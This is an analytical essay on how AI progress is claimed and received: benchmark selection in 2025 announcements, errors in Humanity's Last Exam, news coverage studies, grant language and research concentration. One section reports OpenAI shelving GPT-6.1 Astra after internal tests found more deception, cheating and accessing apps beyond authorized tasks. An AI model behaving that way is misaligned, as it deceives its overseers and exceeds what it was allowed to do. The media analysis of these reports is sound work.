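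Companies mostly use GPQA Diamond to show what a model knows. That is fine in principle, because a test can be valid for a purpose its designers did not intend. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in three sciences, but not that anyone can supervise the model.

Baack and colleagues argue that a high GPQA score suggests a potentially dangerous model whose abilities have outpaced human oversight, and that companies benefit from this impression. They have a point, since the better models do on these questions, the more urgent the problem of overseeing them becomes. But a score alone can't show that oversight has failed, because that depends on how well the available procedures work. It's also unclear whether many readers of an announcement know GPQA's purpose, so the impression of danger may reach very few of them.

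### Reported errors in Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own agent and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions without images and found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. Whether the research supported the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

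The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* partly explains the error rate. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The rule that leading models had to fail a question made this worse. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950, the rule removes the 760 they solve and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that gives the true answer to one counts as failing it. The error rate then rises from 5% among the submissions to about 21% in the exam.

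The audit did not stop companies from using the exam. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after the audit, according to Baack and colleagues. Somewhat less than half of the time between its release in January and the end of the year fell after the audit, so companies used it at least as often as before. Its use might have spread even faster without the audit.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked all 2,500 questions with experts and language models. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed unclear wording or notation, and some uncertain questions only needed a specialist the team didn't have, so these counts don't show that three quarters of the answers were wrong.

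Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. The faults had lowered the models' scores, so companies that kept reporting the original scores were, if anything, understating their models' abilities. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which sells models itself, and they used models to help check the questions, which could bias the corrected answers toward those that models tend to give. But experts made the final decisions, and this bias is unlikely to explain such large gains.

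Companies' continued use of the exam therefore suggests that they don't require a test to be accurate, but it is poor evidence that they prefer flattering ones. A well-known test lets a company compare its model with everyone else's even if the test has faults, while a corrected version is of little use for that until competitors adopt it too.

### Innocent reasons for a selective table

Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in announcements work more as flexible devices for telling a story of progress than as standard measurements. Their data fit that conclusion, but also more ordinary explanations. A company that sells a coding assistant will report coding tests, and one that makes a video model needs tests that don't apply to its competitors' models. Old tests stop being useful when every model does well on them, and new abilities need new tests. For example, all 12 of the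 highlighted benchmarks for strategic planning came out in 2025. Announcements also have limited space, and a company may put the remaining scores in its technical report.

The study's design limits what it can say about motives:

- It covers one year, so it can't show whether companies have become more selective.
- One researcher assigned the benchmarks to categories. The others reviewed the decisions, but nobody measured agreement between independent annotators.
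- It leaves out model cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's limits and safety tests.
- It records which benchmarks the announcements mention and how they label them, not what the surrounding sentences claim.

The third limit matters for the study's finding that none of the 231 benchmarks addressed bias, harm or security. That finding covers only the announcements, not everything the companies published. It also depends on whether factual accuracy counts as safety, since the eighth most popular benchmark, SimpleQA, tests it. Even so, a reader who saw only the announcements would have learned a lot about what the models could do but very little about how they might cause harm.

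Choosing which scores to report can mislead readers even when every score is correct. If a company runs 20 tests on a model that is no better overall than a competitor's, and the higher scorer on each test is random, the company's model will lead on about ten. If the announcement includes only those ten, readers will see ten wins out of ten. To find out how often this happens, researchers could compare the tests in each announcement with those that appear only in the model card. If the omitted scores improved as much as the announced ones, innocent explanations for the omissions would be much more plausible.

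### Coding benefit, beneficiary and risk together

None of these counts tests the benefit step or the risk step directly. Birhane and colleagues did code papers for social need and harm, but only famous ones up to 2019, and Zhang and colleagues interpreted company marketing without counting anything. A more decisive study would take each passage that reports a capability gain and ask the same questions about it:

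1. What improved, by how much, and compared with what?
2. Does the passage claim that the gain will make someone better off, and does it give evidence?
3. Who is that someone? "Hospital pharmacists" is an answer that a reader could check, while "humanity" hardly is.
4. Does the same passage mention a way in which the gain could do harm?

Two invented sentences show how descriptions of the same result can differ. "Our model sets a new state of the art in finding software flaws" reports only a gain. "Our model finds 30% more software flaws, which should help hospitals protect patients' records, although criminals could use it to break into them" also gives a benefit, a beneficiary and a risk. Both sentences might score zero on a word list, and a table of benchmarks would record the same test for each.

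The passage is the right unit to code because few people who read a headline score also read the model card, which may be hundreds of pages long. But coders should also record whether the risk appears elsewhere in the announcement or in the model card, so that a company that puts its warning in another document isn't counted the same as one that gives no warning.

The sample should include both ordinary and famous papers, and announcements from several years. With 400 randomly chosen passages from each group, the margin of error on a percentage would be at most about five points. Two people should code every passage independently, with company names removed, and report their agreement on each question as kappa.

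The first question would also help separate exaggeration from accurate praise. If authors call a 30-point gain "significant" and a one-point gain "modest", readers can learn something about the size of a gain from the adjective, but they can't if authors use "significant" for both. The other three questions would test the critics' broader complaint, which would look weak if most claims of a benefit came with a statement of who would receive it and what could go wrong.

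## How the press reports capability gains

Most people learn about a capability gain from the news rather than from a paper's abstract or a release announcement. Journalists can repeat a company's claim of progress, check it or dispute it. Studies of coverage before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 mostly found that they repeated it. Coverage has since become more cautious in tone, but journalists can write cautiously and still accept everything a company says about what its model can do.

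### Industry sources in early coverage

The best-known early study is Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, 2018), which examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists often presented AI products as competent solutions to problems ranging from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether they were the best solutions.

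According to the same press release, a third of the articles relied on industry sources. But Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, writes that 33% of the individual sources were from industry. If Nielsen is right, the share of articles that quoted at least one executive could have been much higher than a third. In both accounts, industry supplied nearly twice as many sources as academia.

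Neither figure measures praise, since an article about a new product may tell readers not to buy it, and an executive may admit that a model failed. The evidence that coverage was uncritical comes mainly from the researchers' reading of the articles, which is harder to check than a count.

Later studies found a similar pattern elsewhere. Nielsen cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". In Chile, Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues searched nearly 7,000 articles from 2008 to 2023 for *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (2025). They found many mentions of US technology companies and few, though increasing, mentions of critical issues. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) describes coverage up to November 2023 as optimistic overall but more reserved about regulation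 and security.

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, show how product launches can set the news agenda. They analyzed 3,560 articles that 13 popular news organizations published between July 2023 and February 2024. The busiest day was July 13, when Google launched its Bard chatbot in Brazil. The outlets published 53 articles about AI that day, 19 of them about the launch, compared with a daily average of about 15. Of the 20 names that appeared most often in the collection, 15 belonged to big technology companies, their products or their leaders.

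Counting how often articles name a company doesn't show whether they promote it or investigate it, since a report on a lawsuit against OpenAI also mentions OpenAI. Public institutions, as well as companies, could set off a wave of coverage. Two of the four busiest days followed new rules from Brazil's electoral court on the use of AI in campaigns.

Hernandes and Corsi partly blame newsroom finances. Specialist reporters are expensive, and a generalist with an hour to write may rely on a press release. Brennen also mentions cuts to science and technology reporting in Britain. The explanation is plausible, but neither study compared well-staffed newsrooms with poorly staffed ones.

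### Articles that quote only a product's makers

The most direct evidence on the sources reporters quote comes from *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), a study of 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained coders recorded whether each article put more weight on AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it quoted had a stake in the product under discussion. University researchers who had built the product counted as having a stake, even if they had no company job.

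| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 59 percentage points, far too large to be chance even with so few articles. But it doesn't show that the quotations caused the tone, since a reporter who sets out to write about biased hiring software will look for its critics, and one assigned to a product launch will call the company. Some journalists also resisted their sources. In *The New York Times*, 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasized drawbacks, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

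Overall, benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. This slight lean toward benefits depends on *The Wall Street Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles and was the most favorable of the three newspapers. If each counted equally, the figures would be about 42% and 40%.

Vicsek and colleagues also looked for grand promises, such as comparisons of AI with electricity or fire. Few articles contained any, and those that did usually gave them only a sentence or two, linked to someone in the industry. Disappointment was more common. A 2021 *New York Times* article, for instance, called IBM's Watson system "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype". At least in these newspapers, journalists were already comparing old claims of progress with results before ChatGPT was released.

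### Ryazanov and colleagues on the year around ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release changed both the amount of coverage and its content. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied articles from the six months before and the six months after the release. The articles came from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. They collected 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although they describe the increase as tenfold in the abstract.

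The researchers used semantic frames, which are templates for kinds of situation, each with its own roles. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" signals the Warning frame, with the artists as the speaker and the use of the images as the topic. Software labeled the frames in every sentence, and the researchers compared how often each frame appeared before and after the release.

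Danger-related frames rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all frames, and the Warning frame's share tripled. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. By these figures, the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377.

A sentence about AI that detects cancer has a danger frame even though AI isn't the threat. Two annotators therefore read 200 danger-related sentences from each period to judge whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Together with the rise in danger frames, these results suggest that descriptions of AI as a danger became roughly two and a half times as common relative to all writing about AI.

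The direction of the change is convincing because the software and both annotators found it, but its size is less certain. Only about 1% of Fox News's articles in the collection came from before the release, so the mix of outlets changed along with the news. The study also ends in May 2023, so it can't show whether the alarm lasted.

Human-like descriptions of AI fell from 3.22% of sentences to 2.33% after the arrival of a conversational AI system. Many of the earlier descriptions came from a fad for pictures of what AI "thinks" celebrities will look like in old age. Because coverage had grown so much, the number of sentences with human-like descriptions still rose from 190 to 1,011.

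### North American caution and general bad news

English-language news has become more cautious, but journalists have not necessarily become equally cautious everywhere. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used articles from January 2022 to September 2024, of which 8,924 were about AI and 4,000, included for comparison, came up in the same search but were mainly about something else.

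Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stated the moral of each story in a sentence and reduced it to a few keywords. A moral counted as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words such as "risk", "privacy" and "accountability". The word "progress", one of ten on a list for innovation, was less typical of North American stories than of those from elsewhere. The models also rated each story as positive, neutral or negative.

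North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral. They were also more often negative, but so were the region's other articles:

| Share of articles rated negative | North America | Other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| About AI | 33.1% | 12.8% to 14.7% |
| Mainly about something else | 40.8% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

When Piper and Pearman adjusted for these ratings, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. They conclude that much of North America's caution about AI reflects a broader habit of negative reporting. Negative coverage in *The New York Times* may therefore be weak evidence that the world has turned against AI. Even in North America, about two thirds of the articles on AI were not negative.

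However, the adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the prompts in the paper's appendix, the models judged how each story represented AI, not how gloomy it was overall. A warning about AI would therefore give an article both a negative rating and a cautionary moral. Comparing only articles with the same rating would then shrink the regional gap even if North American journalists were especially worried about AI.

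The comparison with other articles avoids this problem in principle, but it may have used the same prompt. If a model was asked how a story about a court case represented AI, it may have rated the court case instead, or a passing mention of AI. The claim that news is generally negative is plausible, but rating the overall tone of each article in a random sample of all news would test it better.

Piper and Pearman estimate that the odds of a story getting a cautionary keyword were about half as high for Indian articles as for North American ones. The odds were also about half as high when GPT-4o assigned the keywords as when Gemini did, so the absolute level of caution means little. The regional difference is more reliable, since it appeared with both models and remained when the researchers left out any one newspaper. But only two outlets represent China, both in English, and one of them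 is *China Daily*, which the Communist Party controls.

### Negative coverage that accepts the capability claim

Suppose a company warns that its next model could do the work of half the country's accountants, and a newspaper prints the warning under an alarming headline, with interviews with three worried accountants. Any sentiment score would rate the article as negative. But if the reporter never asks how well the model does accounts, the newspaper has accepted the company's claim about the model's ability without checking it. The company may even be pleased, because investors and customers will read that its model is powerful.

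In some articles about a capability gain, critics dispute its benefits or risks but not the gain itself. Much of the serious criticism of AI does the same, and this can be reasonable when the capability is well established. It becomes a problem when nobody outside the company has tested the model, because the criticism makes the article look more skeptical than it is.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit found a related pattern in AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo*. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes their argument that the newspapers went beyond hyping AI, reporting power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens and comparing AI to nuclear weapons. But the newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain, which the researchers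 call "open-ended technological inevitability".

Magalhães objects that this serves the interests of big technology companies, and would have liked more space for people who call for radical resistance. A journalist could answer that the companies do have the power to push AI into people's lives, which Magalhães grants. Some capability gains will happen whether or not journalists welcome them. The objection is stronger when "AI will transform medicine" appears as background to a debate about who should control AI, because that sentence is a forecast about capability and benefit that needs evidence.

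Ryazanov and colleagues also found that, among the danger-related sentences, the share describing a broad or unspecified threat from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one annotator and from 16% to 30.5% for the other. Readers can hardly check an unspecified threat or the capability it would require.

Reports of actual harm, by contrast, can show what AI software does without relying on its makers' claims. For example, Brazilian newspapers reported that school students had used AI to make fake pornographic images of classmates. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to summarize negative impacts in 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, and found at least one in 16,312 of them, or 38%. Societal risks came up most often, and existential and environmental risks least. The count includes both actual and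 predicted harms, so it doesn't measure how much of the coverage is about harms that have happened. Still, it suggests that news readers see far more about harm than readers of the 2025 release announcements, which highlighted no benchmarks for bias, harm or security.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The word "quite" makes the shortfall sound small, and "the bar" doesn't specify what the model had done.

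News organizations described the decision in very different ways:

- Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote in its headline that OpenAI had shelved the model "after internal safety tests". Its report quoted the company's view that the model fell short of its standards, along with the *Journal*'s account of more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.
- Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, put the company's own phrase in the headline of the entertainment news site TheWrap, in quotation marks.
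- Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited *The New York Times* for the technology site Engadget and named the problem in the headline.
- Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, used the harshest words, for the phone and technology site Android Authority.

Quotation marks show that a phrase is the company's, but a headline built around that phrase still describes the event in the company's terms. "Deceptive behavior" is more informative. "Lied" and "cheated" are vivid, but they suggest an intention that a test may not have established. All four accounts are based on OpenAI's internal testing, so even the harshest headline depended on what the company had found and what reporters could learn about it.

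Gangwar's article combines a negative tone with an unexamined capability claim. Below the headline about lying and cheating, it mentions an expectation of "a major improvement" on GPT-6 Astra, which it calls "already impressive", particularly in working without human help. The sentence doesn't identify who expected this, and readers couldn't check it because OpenAI never released the model. The claim may well be true. If so, the safety failure is more worrying, because a deceptive model can do more damage if it works well unsupervised, and that is a reason to report where the claim came from.

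When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the website TecStudio reported in a Portuguese headline that the model had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but that users were pointing out failures. TecStudio questioned the claim of progress by contrasting a test result with ordinary use, but its headline left out the model's lower score of 70.3% in the standard setup. A reader who remembered September would also want to know how the new model did on the safety tests its predecessor had failed. One headline can't show whether journalists often connected the release to those earlier failures, but a study of the November coverage could easily count how many did.

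### Coding tone, source and evaluation separately

A sentiment score reduces an article to one value, which doesn't show whether the writer dislikes the technology, fears it or doubts that it works. The statements "this model will put translators out of work" and "this model can't translate" may get the same negative score, although their writers disagree about what the model can do.

Vicsek and colleagues came closest to solving this, because they coded sources separately from benefits and costs and recorded whether an article said that the AI worked well. The next step would be to code each capability claim in an article for its tone, its source and what the writer does with it. The table applies this to Gangwar's sentence, the Watson article and two invented examples:

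| Claim | Tone | Source of the claim | Writer's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra would be a major improvement | Positive, in a negative article | Not named | Repeats it |
| Watson would achieve grand things | Negative | Earlier promises about Watson | Compares it with results and rejects it |
| "Our model could replace half of all accountants," a company warns | Negative | Company | Repeats it |
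| A company says its model found 30 software flaws, and two outside engineers confirm 28 | Positive | Company | Checks it and mostly accepts it |

The bottom row shows why coders shouldn't treat coverage as credulous just because it is favorable. A journalist who checks a claim and finds it true has done the job properly. Dismissing a real capability gain without checking is also a reporting error.

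These codes would allow a fairer comparison between newspapers. Suppose two newspapers each publish 100 articles on new models, 40 of them negative. If one newspaper checks the main capability claim in five articles and the other in 35, both will get the same sentiment score, although the second is far more useful to someone who wants to know what AI can do.

Researchers could separate the effect of sources from the choice of topic by comparing articles about the same event, such as the September decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. They could record which reporters relied on OpenAI's statement, which had sources inside the company and which asked outside experts, then compare how each described the model's abilities. Two people should code the articles independently, without seeing the outlet's name. A language model could then code thousands of articles, if its codes agree with theirs on who made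 a claim and whether anyone checked it.

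## Whether the wording steers money and research priorities

Grant officials and investors also read claims of progress, and unlike most newspaper readers, they decide who gets money for further research. People who complain that hype "drives funding" are usually making three claims: that funders write in the language of progress, that applicants who use it get more money, and that it changes what researchers study. Any of these could be true without the others. A foundation could fill its calls for proposals with talk of progress and then fund the applicants who make the most modest claims. Or it could favor applicants who use such language, but for projects they would have carried out anyway.

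### Defense grants and the "one small problem"

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined how the US Department of Defense asks academics for research proposals. They downloaded 46,175 grant solicitations from a government website and narrowed them to 7,187 defense documents from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search the collection and find programs that the department reissues regularly, then read selected calls closely.

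They found a recurring pattern that they call the "one small problem" caveat, in which officials praise an existing approach, add that it does not yet work under realistic conditions, and ask for research to close the gap. In a 2021 call, for instance, officials credited reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on "problems of practical interest". Ten years earlier, officials had complained that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" rather than average people. Praising an approach while naming its shortcoming makes the case for giving it more money.

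It is hard to see how else a research call could read, since nobody wants to fund a method that has never shown promise or a problem that someone has already solved. The caveat is suspicious only when the praise lacks support. Widder and colleagues do have examples of that. A 2020 call cited the success of self-driving cars on US roads, though at the time those cars were still in trials within narrowly defined areas. The next year, officials predicted without any evidence that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. (That forecast has aged well, which shows that an unsupported claim of progress can still be right.)

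The department did not always share the enthusiasm for deep learning. In 2017 and 2018, long after deep learning had come to dominate image recognition, officials were still writing about its "crippling fragility", and several calls ruled it out. Widder and colleagues found that techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became prominent among academics. Between versions of a 2013 call for social science, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm used in a kind of model that was popular at the time. Researchers' fashions and the calls therefore shape each other, which Widder and colleagues describe as mutual enlistment.

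Their study is good evidence that progress language appears in defense calls. It can't show how common the caveat is, because they interpreted selected documents instead of counting. They also did not look at which proposals won.

### Calls for "AI for social good"

Civilian funders use similar language. Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Funding AI for Good*, read 35 calls and grant announcements from 23 funders, including governments, foundations and technology companies. In these documents, the funders offered a total of about $410 million for using AI or related methods on social problems such as public health and climate change. The researchers placed the wording on a spectrum from "techno-centric", which puts the technology first, to "balanced", which gives understanding the problem as much weight as the technology.

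Microsoft's announcement of a humanitarian program is near the techno-centric end. It called AI a "game changer" for relief organizations but did not explain which of their difficulties AI could remove. Another announcement stressed that developing countries must not be "left behind in the AI revolution", which assumes the revolution will be good for them. The Mozilla Foundation, by contrast, opened a call by noting AI's large carbon footprint, then asked whether AI could help catalog environmental damage. The Wellcome Trust's call addressed a specific problem, anxiety and depression in young people, and built on existing evidence about what helps them.

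These differences matter most for the benefit step. Microsoft takes the benefit for granted in its wording, while Mozilla leaves applicants to demonstrate it. Lin and colleagues also found that funders often asked for technical products as outcomes. A team could therefore deliver everything its funder asked for, such as an accurate model and a published dataset, without helping anyone.

The sample came from English-language Google searches, and the researchers deliberately didn't count how many documents fell at each end of the spectrum. They also selected documents that mentioned AI or data-driven technology, and a funder that has already decided to pay for AI will naturally speak well of it. Comparing these calls with what the same funders write about vaccines or clean water would show whether they describe AI unusually favorably.

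### Promotional words in grant proposals

The best data on whether promotional wording wins money come from science in general, not from AI. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the full text of 13,520 proposals submitted from 2015 to 2022 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of science in Denmark. The foundation funded 16.8% of them. Including the rejected proposals matters because a study of funded proposals alone can't show how the two groups differ.

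Peng and colleagues counted 139 promotional words, using the list from Millar's team that other researchers later applied to NeurIPS abstracts. The median proposal had one such word in every 100. Successful proposals had more, and the difference remained after adjustment for the applicant's earlier publications, citations and grants, the proposal's length and readability, and other factors. In simplified form, their model is

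ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + 0.377x + controls

where p is the probability of funding and x is the percentage of promotional words. Each additional percentage point multiplies the odds of success by e^0.377, or about 1.46. At the median of 1%, the estimated chance of success was 14.8%. By the same formula, a proposal with 2% would have a chance of about 20%.

Peng and colleagues also report a near doubling, from 11% to 21%, as promotional words rise from almost none to roughly 2% of a proposal, or about 57 words in one of average length. The association also appeared in a smaller sample of 3,210 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation (NSF), although all came from one university.

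The words themselves may not have caused the difference, because the model has no direct measure of how good each idea was. The word list includes "rigorous", "reproducible", "interdisciplinary" and "experienced", which can accurately describe what funders want, and an applicant whose plan is rigorous has more reason to call it that.

Some of the other results fit this explanation. Among funded projects, those whose proposals had more promotional words led to papers in journals with higher impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles). The predicted average was 6.9 for proposals with 1% promotional words and 8.6 for those with 2%. Applicants who praised their projects more may have had better projects, though the same style might also have impressed journal editors. Novelty is a less likely explanation. Proposals with more promotional words combined earlier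 research in more unusual ways, but such combinations did not improve the chance of funding.

Peng and colleagues then replaced promotional words in the proposals with neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique", and had a language model rate the tone of both versions. When they replaced every promotional word, the tone became less positive in about nine out of ten proposals to the US agencies. This is unsurprising, since they had chosen the synonyms for their neutral tone. No human reviewer compared the versions. A further analysis counts against tone as the explanation for the link between promotional words and funding. When the researchers included both tone and promotional words in one statistical model, only the words predicted funding.

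The effect of promotional language may also depend on how innovative the work is. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 articles in *Nature Communications* along with their published reviews. Stronger promotion was associated with more favorable comments on novelty for the most innovative articles, but with more disagreement among reviewers for moderately innovative ones. If promotion helps mainly when the work is innovative, reviewers are less gullible than critics of hype sometimes suggest. But the journal had accepted all of these articles, so the study doesn't show whether promotion helped any of them get accepted.

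### Hype and the value of AI startups

EIX's *Hype* (2025), an article for entrepreneurs, summarizes a study of hype and investment in AI startups that Judy Rady and three colleagues published in the *Journal of Business Venturing*. They examined 302 startups that raised 880 rounds of venture capital between 2011 and 2023. For each round, they collected the startup's press releases from the preceding year, nearly 20,000 in all, and measured hype by counting words such as "revolutionary" and by analyzing exaggeration as a figure of speech.

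Low to moderate hype went with higher valuations, but beyond a certain point more hype went with lower ones. One can write such a curve as

V = a + bh − ch²

where V is the valuation, h is the amount of hype, and b and c are positive. It peaks at h = b/(2c). The location of the peak matters to a founder, but the researchers found that it was not fixed. Startups could get away with more hype if they had growing revenue or a consistent identity as AI companies, or if the media were paying a lot of attention to AI. Frequent acquisitions of other AI companies helped too. When all these conditions came together, the curve turned around and even extreme hype went with higher valuations.

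Tech Policy Press' *Why Tech Hype Is Rising* argues that venture capital depends on hype, because inflated expectations raise valuations and higher valuations attract more capital. The startup study supports this argument for boom years, but at other times investors seem to have penalized founders who promised too much.

The study has the same problem with causation as the grant research. A startup with a product that sells has more to boast about and is also worth more. The sample includes only companies that had raised venture capital, so it leaves out startups whose boasts put off every investor. This could make hype look safer than it is. A high valuation shows only what investors agreed to pay, not whether the technology worked or even whether the investment paid off.

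### Research on fewer datasets

Studies of whether progress claims change what researchers work on mostly test whether defining progress as a higher score on a shared benchmark draws people toward certain problems and methods. That claim is broader than one about wording, and evidence for it doesn't show that words like "groundbreaking" have any effect.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used Papers With Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to the datasets they used. For 133 research tasks, such as recognizing faces, they measured how unevenly papers were spread over the available datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

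G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses. The researchers multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. A value of 0 means papers used all datasets equally, and 1 means they all used the same one.

By 2020 the median coefficient for a task was 0.60. For a task with four datasets, that could mean one accounted for 70% of the uses and the other three for 10% each. After adjustment for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the four-dataset example, the leading dataset's share would grow from about 62% to 70%, a clear but not enormous change. The increase was weaker in language processing, where some versions of the analysis showed a decrease.

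Researchers kept making new datasets but tested their systems on the famous ones, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain the concentration. In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that task. Yet in more than half, papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks at least 57.8% of the time. Twelve institutions, most of them Western, introduced the datasets that accounted for over half of all uses.

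Koch and colleagues offer innocent reasons for this. A benchmark is useful only if many people use it, and some datasets, such as logs from self-driving cars, are too expensive or private for most universities to collect. The figures also end in 2020. Companies' release announcements in 2025 had few benchmarks in common, which is almost the opposite problem.

### One family of methods after 2012

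In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue more broadly that benchmarks narrowed the field's methods. They interviewed researchers, officials and executives, and estimated publication rates for different machine learning techniques from 1993 to 2018. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while papers on other approaches stayed about level, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank.

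They trace this to the early shared tests. Under the system DARPA adopted for speech recognition, the team with the most accurate program would win the grant. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the agency had the authority and resources to make such tests the norm. In 1987 a statistical program narrowly beat one built from hand-written rules, and the following year it won clearly. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", according to one of the scientists who worked on it. In this case, awarding grants by score moved money toward a better method.

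The way researchers present results may also have changed which methods look good. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a plot of how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. A method that learned from little data would stand out on the plot even if its final accuracy was ordinary. Koch and Peterson report that tables of final scores have largely replaced these curves. In such a table, a method that needs a thousand examples ranks above one that needs a million only if it is also more accurate. This is the most plausible way the form of a progress claim could affect what people choose to work on, though Koch and Peterson do not test it separately.

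*Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field can lose ideas that score poorly on benchmarks. Around 2000, neural networks scored worse on benchmarks than support vector machines, a rival technique, so researchers turned away from them. Neural translation methods existed by 1997 but did not win on benchmarks until the 2010s. These ideas survived because some people kept working on them. Lotfi and colleagues worry about other ideas that didn't survive and can't be counted.

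A modestly worded paper can still succeed. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other to produce realistic data, did not claim to beat existing methods. A reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for NeurIPS, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

### Results, cheap computing and paying customers

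Research might have narrowed in much the same way without any progress language. The simplest alternative explanation is that deep learning worked. Publications took off the year after its 2012 victory on ImageNet. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that there had been "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and that it took striking benchmark results to change people's minds. On this account, people had been prejudiced against deep learning, and the results corrected that. The defense calls also fit this explanation, since officials came to favor deep learning years after its successes.

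Cheaper computing explains the timing of deep learning's rise better than benchmarks do. Benchmarks had shaped machine learning for 25 years before 2012, and several families of methods had led the field at different times during that period. If scoring systems by accuracy were enough to produce a single dominant method, that should have happened much earlier. By 2012, researchers could train large networks on graphics chips and had datasets big enough to make it worthwhile. The winning network that year closely resembled a design from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable values instead of 10,000. Koch and Peterson accept this, and attribute deep learning's victory more to data and computing than to any intellectual advance.

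Companies also had their own reasons to fund AI research. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on it in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. An advertising business profits from more accurate predictions, whatever anyone calls them. Making networks bigger was also a safe investment. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power at least guarantees some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. Lotfi and colleagues cite research by Klinger and others that found less variety in AI work involving the private sector than in academic work, as one would expect if commercial money affected what gets studied.

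Benchmarks still play a role under these explanations, though a smaller one. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which appears to be a later version of Koch and Peterson's argument, claims that benchmarks and large networks reinforce each other, because benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and the networks are so hard to understand that researchers have little else to judge them by. This is plausible. Cheap computing would probably have made deep learning dominant anyway, but a field that judged methods by accuracy alone had little reason to keep supporting the alternatives.

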